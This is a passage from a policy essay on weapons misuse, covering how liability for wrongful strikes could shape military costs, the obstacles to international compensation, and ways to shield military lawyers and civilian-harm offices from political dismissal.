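Liability could also affect how an army uses its weapons. Under the conditions described earlier, launching 50 munitions would result in about five wrong strikes. If each wrong strike cost the state $1 million in compensation, the total would be $5 million, or $100,000 per launch. If an extra scouting flight cost $30,000 per launch and halved the number of wrong strikes, it would save $50,000 per launch in compensation. Without liability, there would be no such saving, and the army would have to pay for the flight out of concern for civilians.

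States would have to agree to such a compensation system, and those that use the most weapons have the least financial reason to agree. States' immunity from lawsuits in foreign courts would be another obstacle. Claimants would also need evidence of who fired the weapon, which may be hard to find if several armies use similar munitions. A rich state might treat the payments as a cost of fighting. Compensation is therefore a poor substitute for an inquiry, although a family that has lost its main earner may need the money long before an inquiry ends.

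### Protecting the overseers

Oversight bodies depend on governments that may later find them inconvenient. In February 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the most senior lawyers of the army and the air force, and said he didn't want military lawyers to be roadblocks. The next month, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close offices it had set up after the Kabul strike to reduce harm to civilians, including a centre that Congress had required by law. The text that states adopted at the UN in September 2026 isn't binding, so it can't oblige a government to keep such bodies.

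Military lawyers who believe that an unwelcome opinion could end their careers may approve a munition they would otherwise have questioned, and the record will show only that a lawyer approved it. Offices that study civilian harm are easy to cut because, when they succeed, nobody can point to the particular deaths they prevented.

A technical safeguard can be more durable than an institutional one. A new minister can't easily remove a time limit from munitions already in storage, but can dismiss an inspector in a day. Legislators can give the inspector some of the same protection with a fixed term, a budget that the ministry doesn't control, and a legal right to see the records. They could also require an army to report every suspected wrong strike to a prosecutor, as the Dutch system does for every use of a weapon, so that the people under suspicion don't decide whether to open an investigation.
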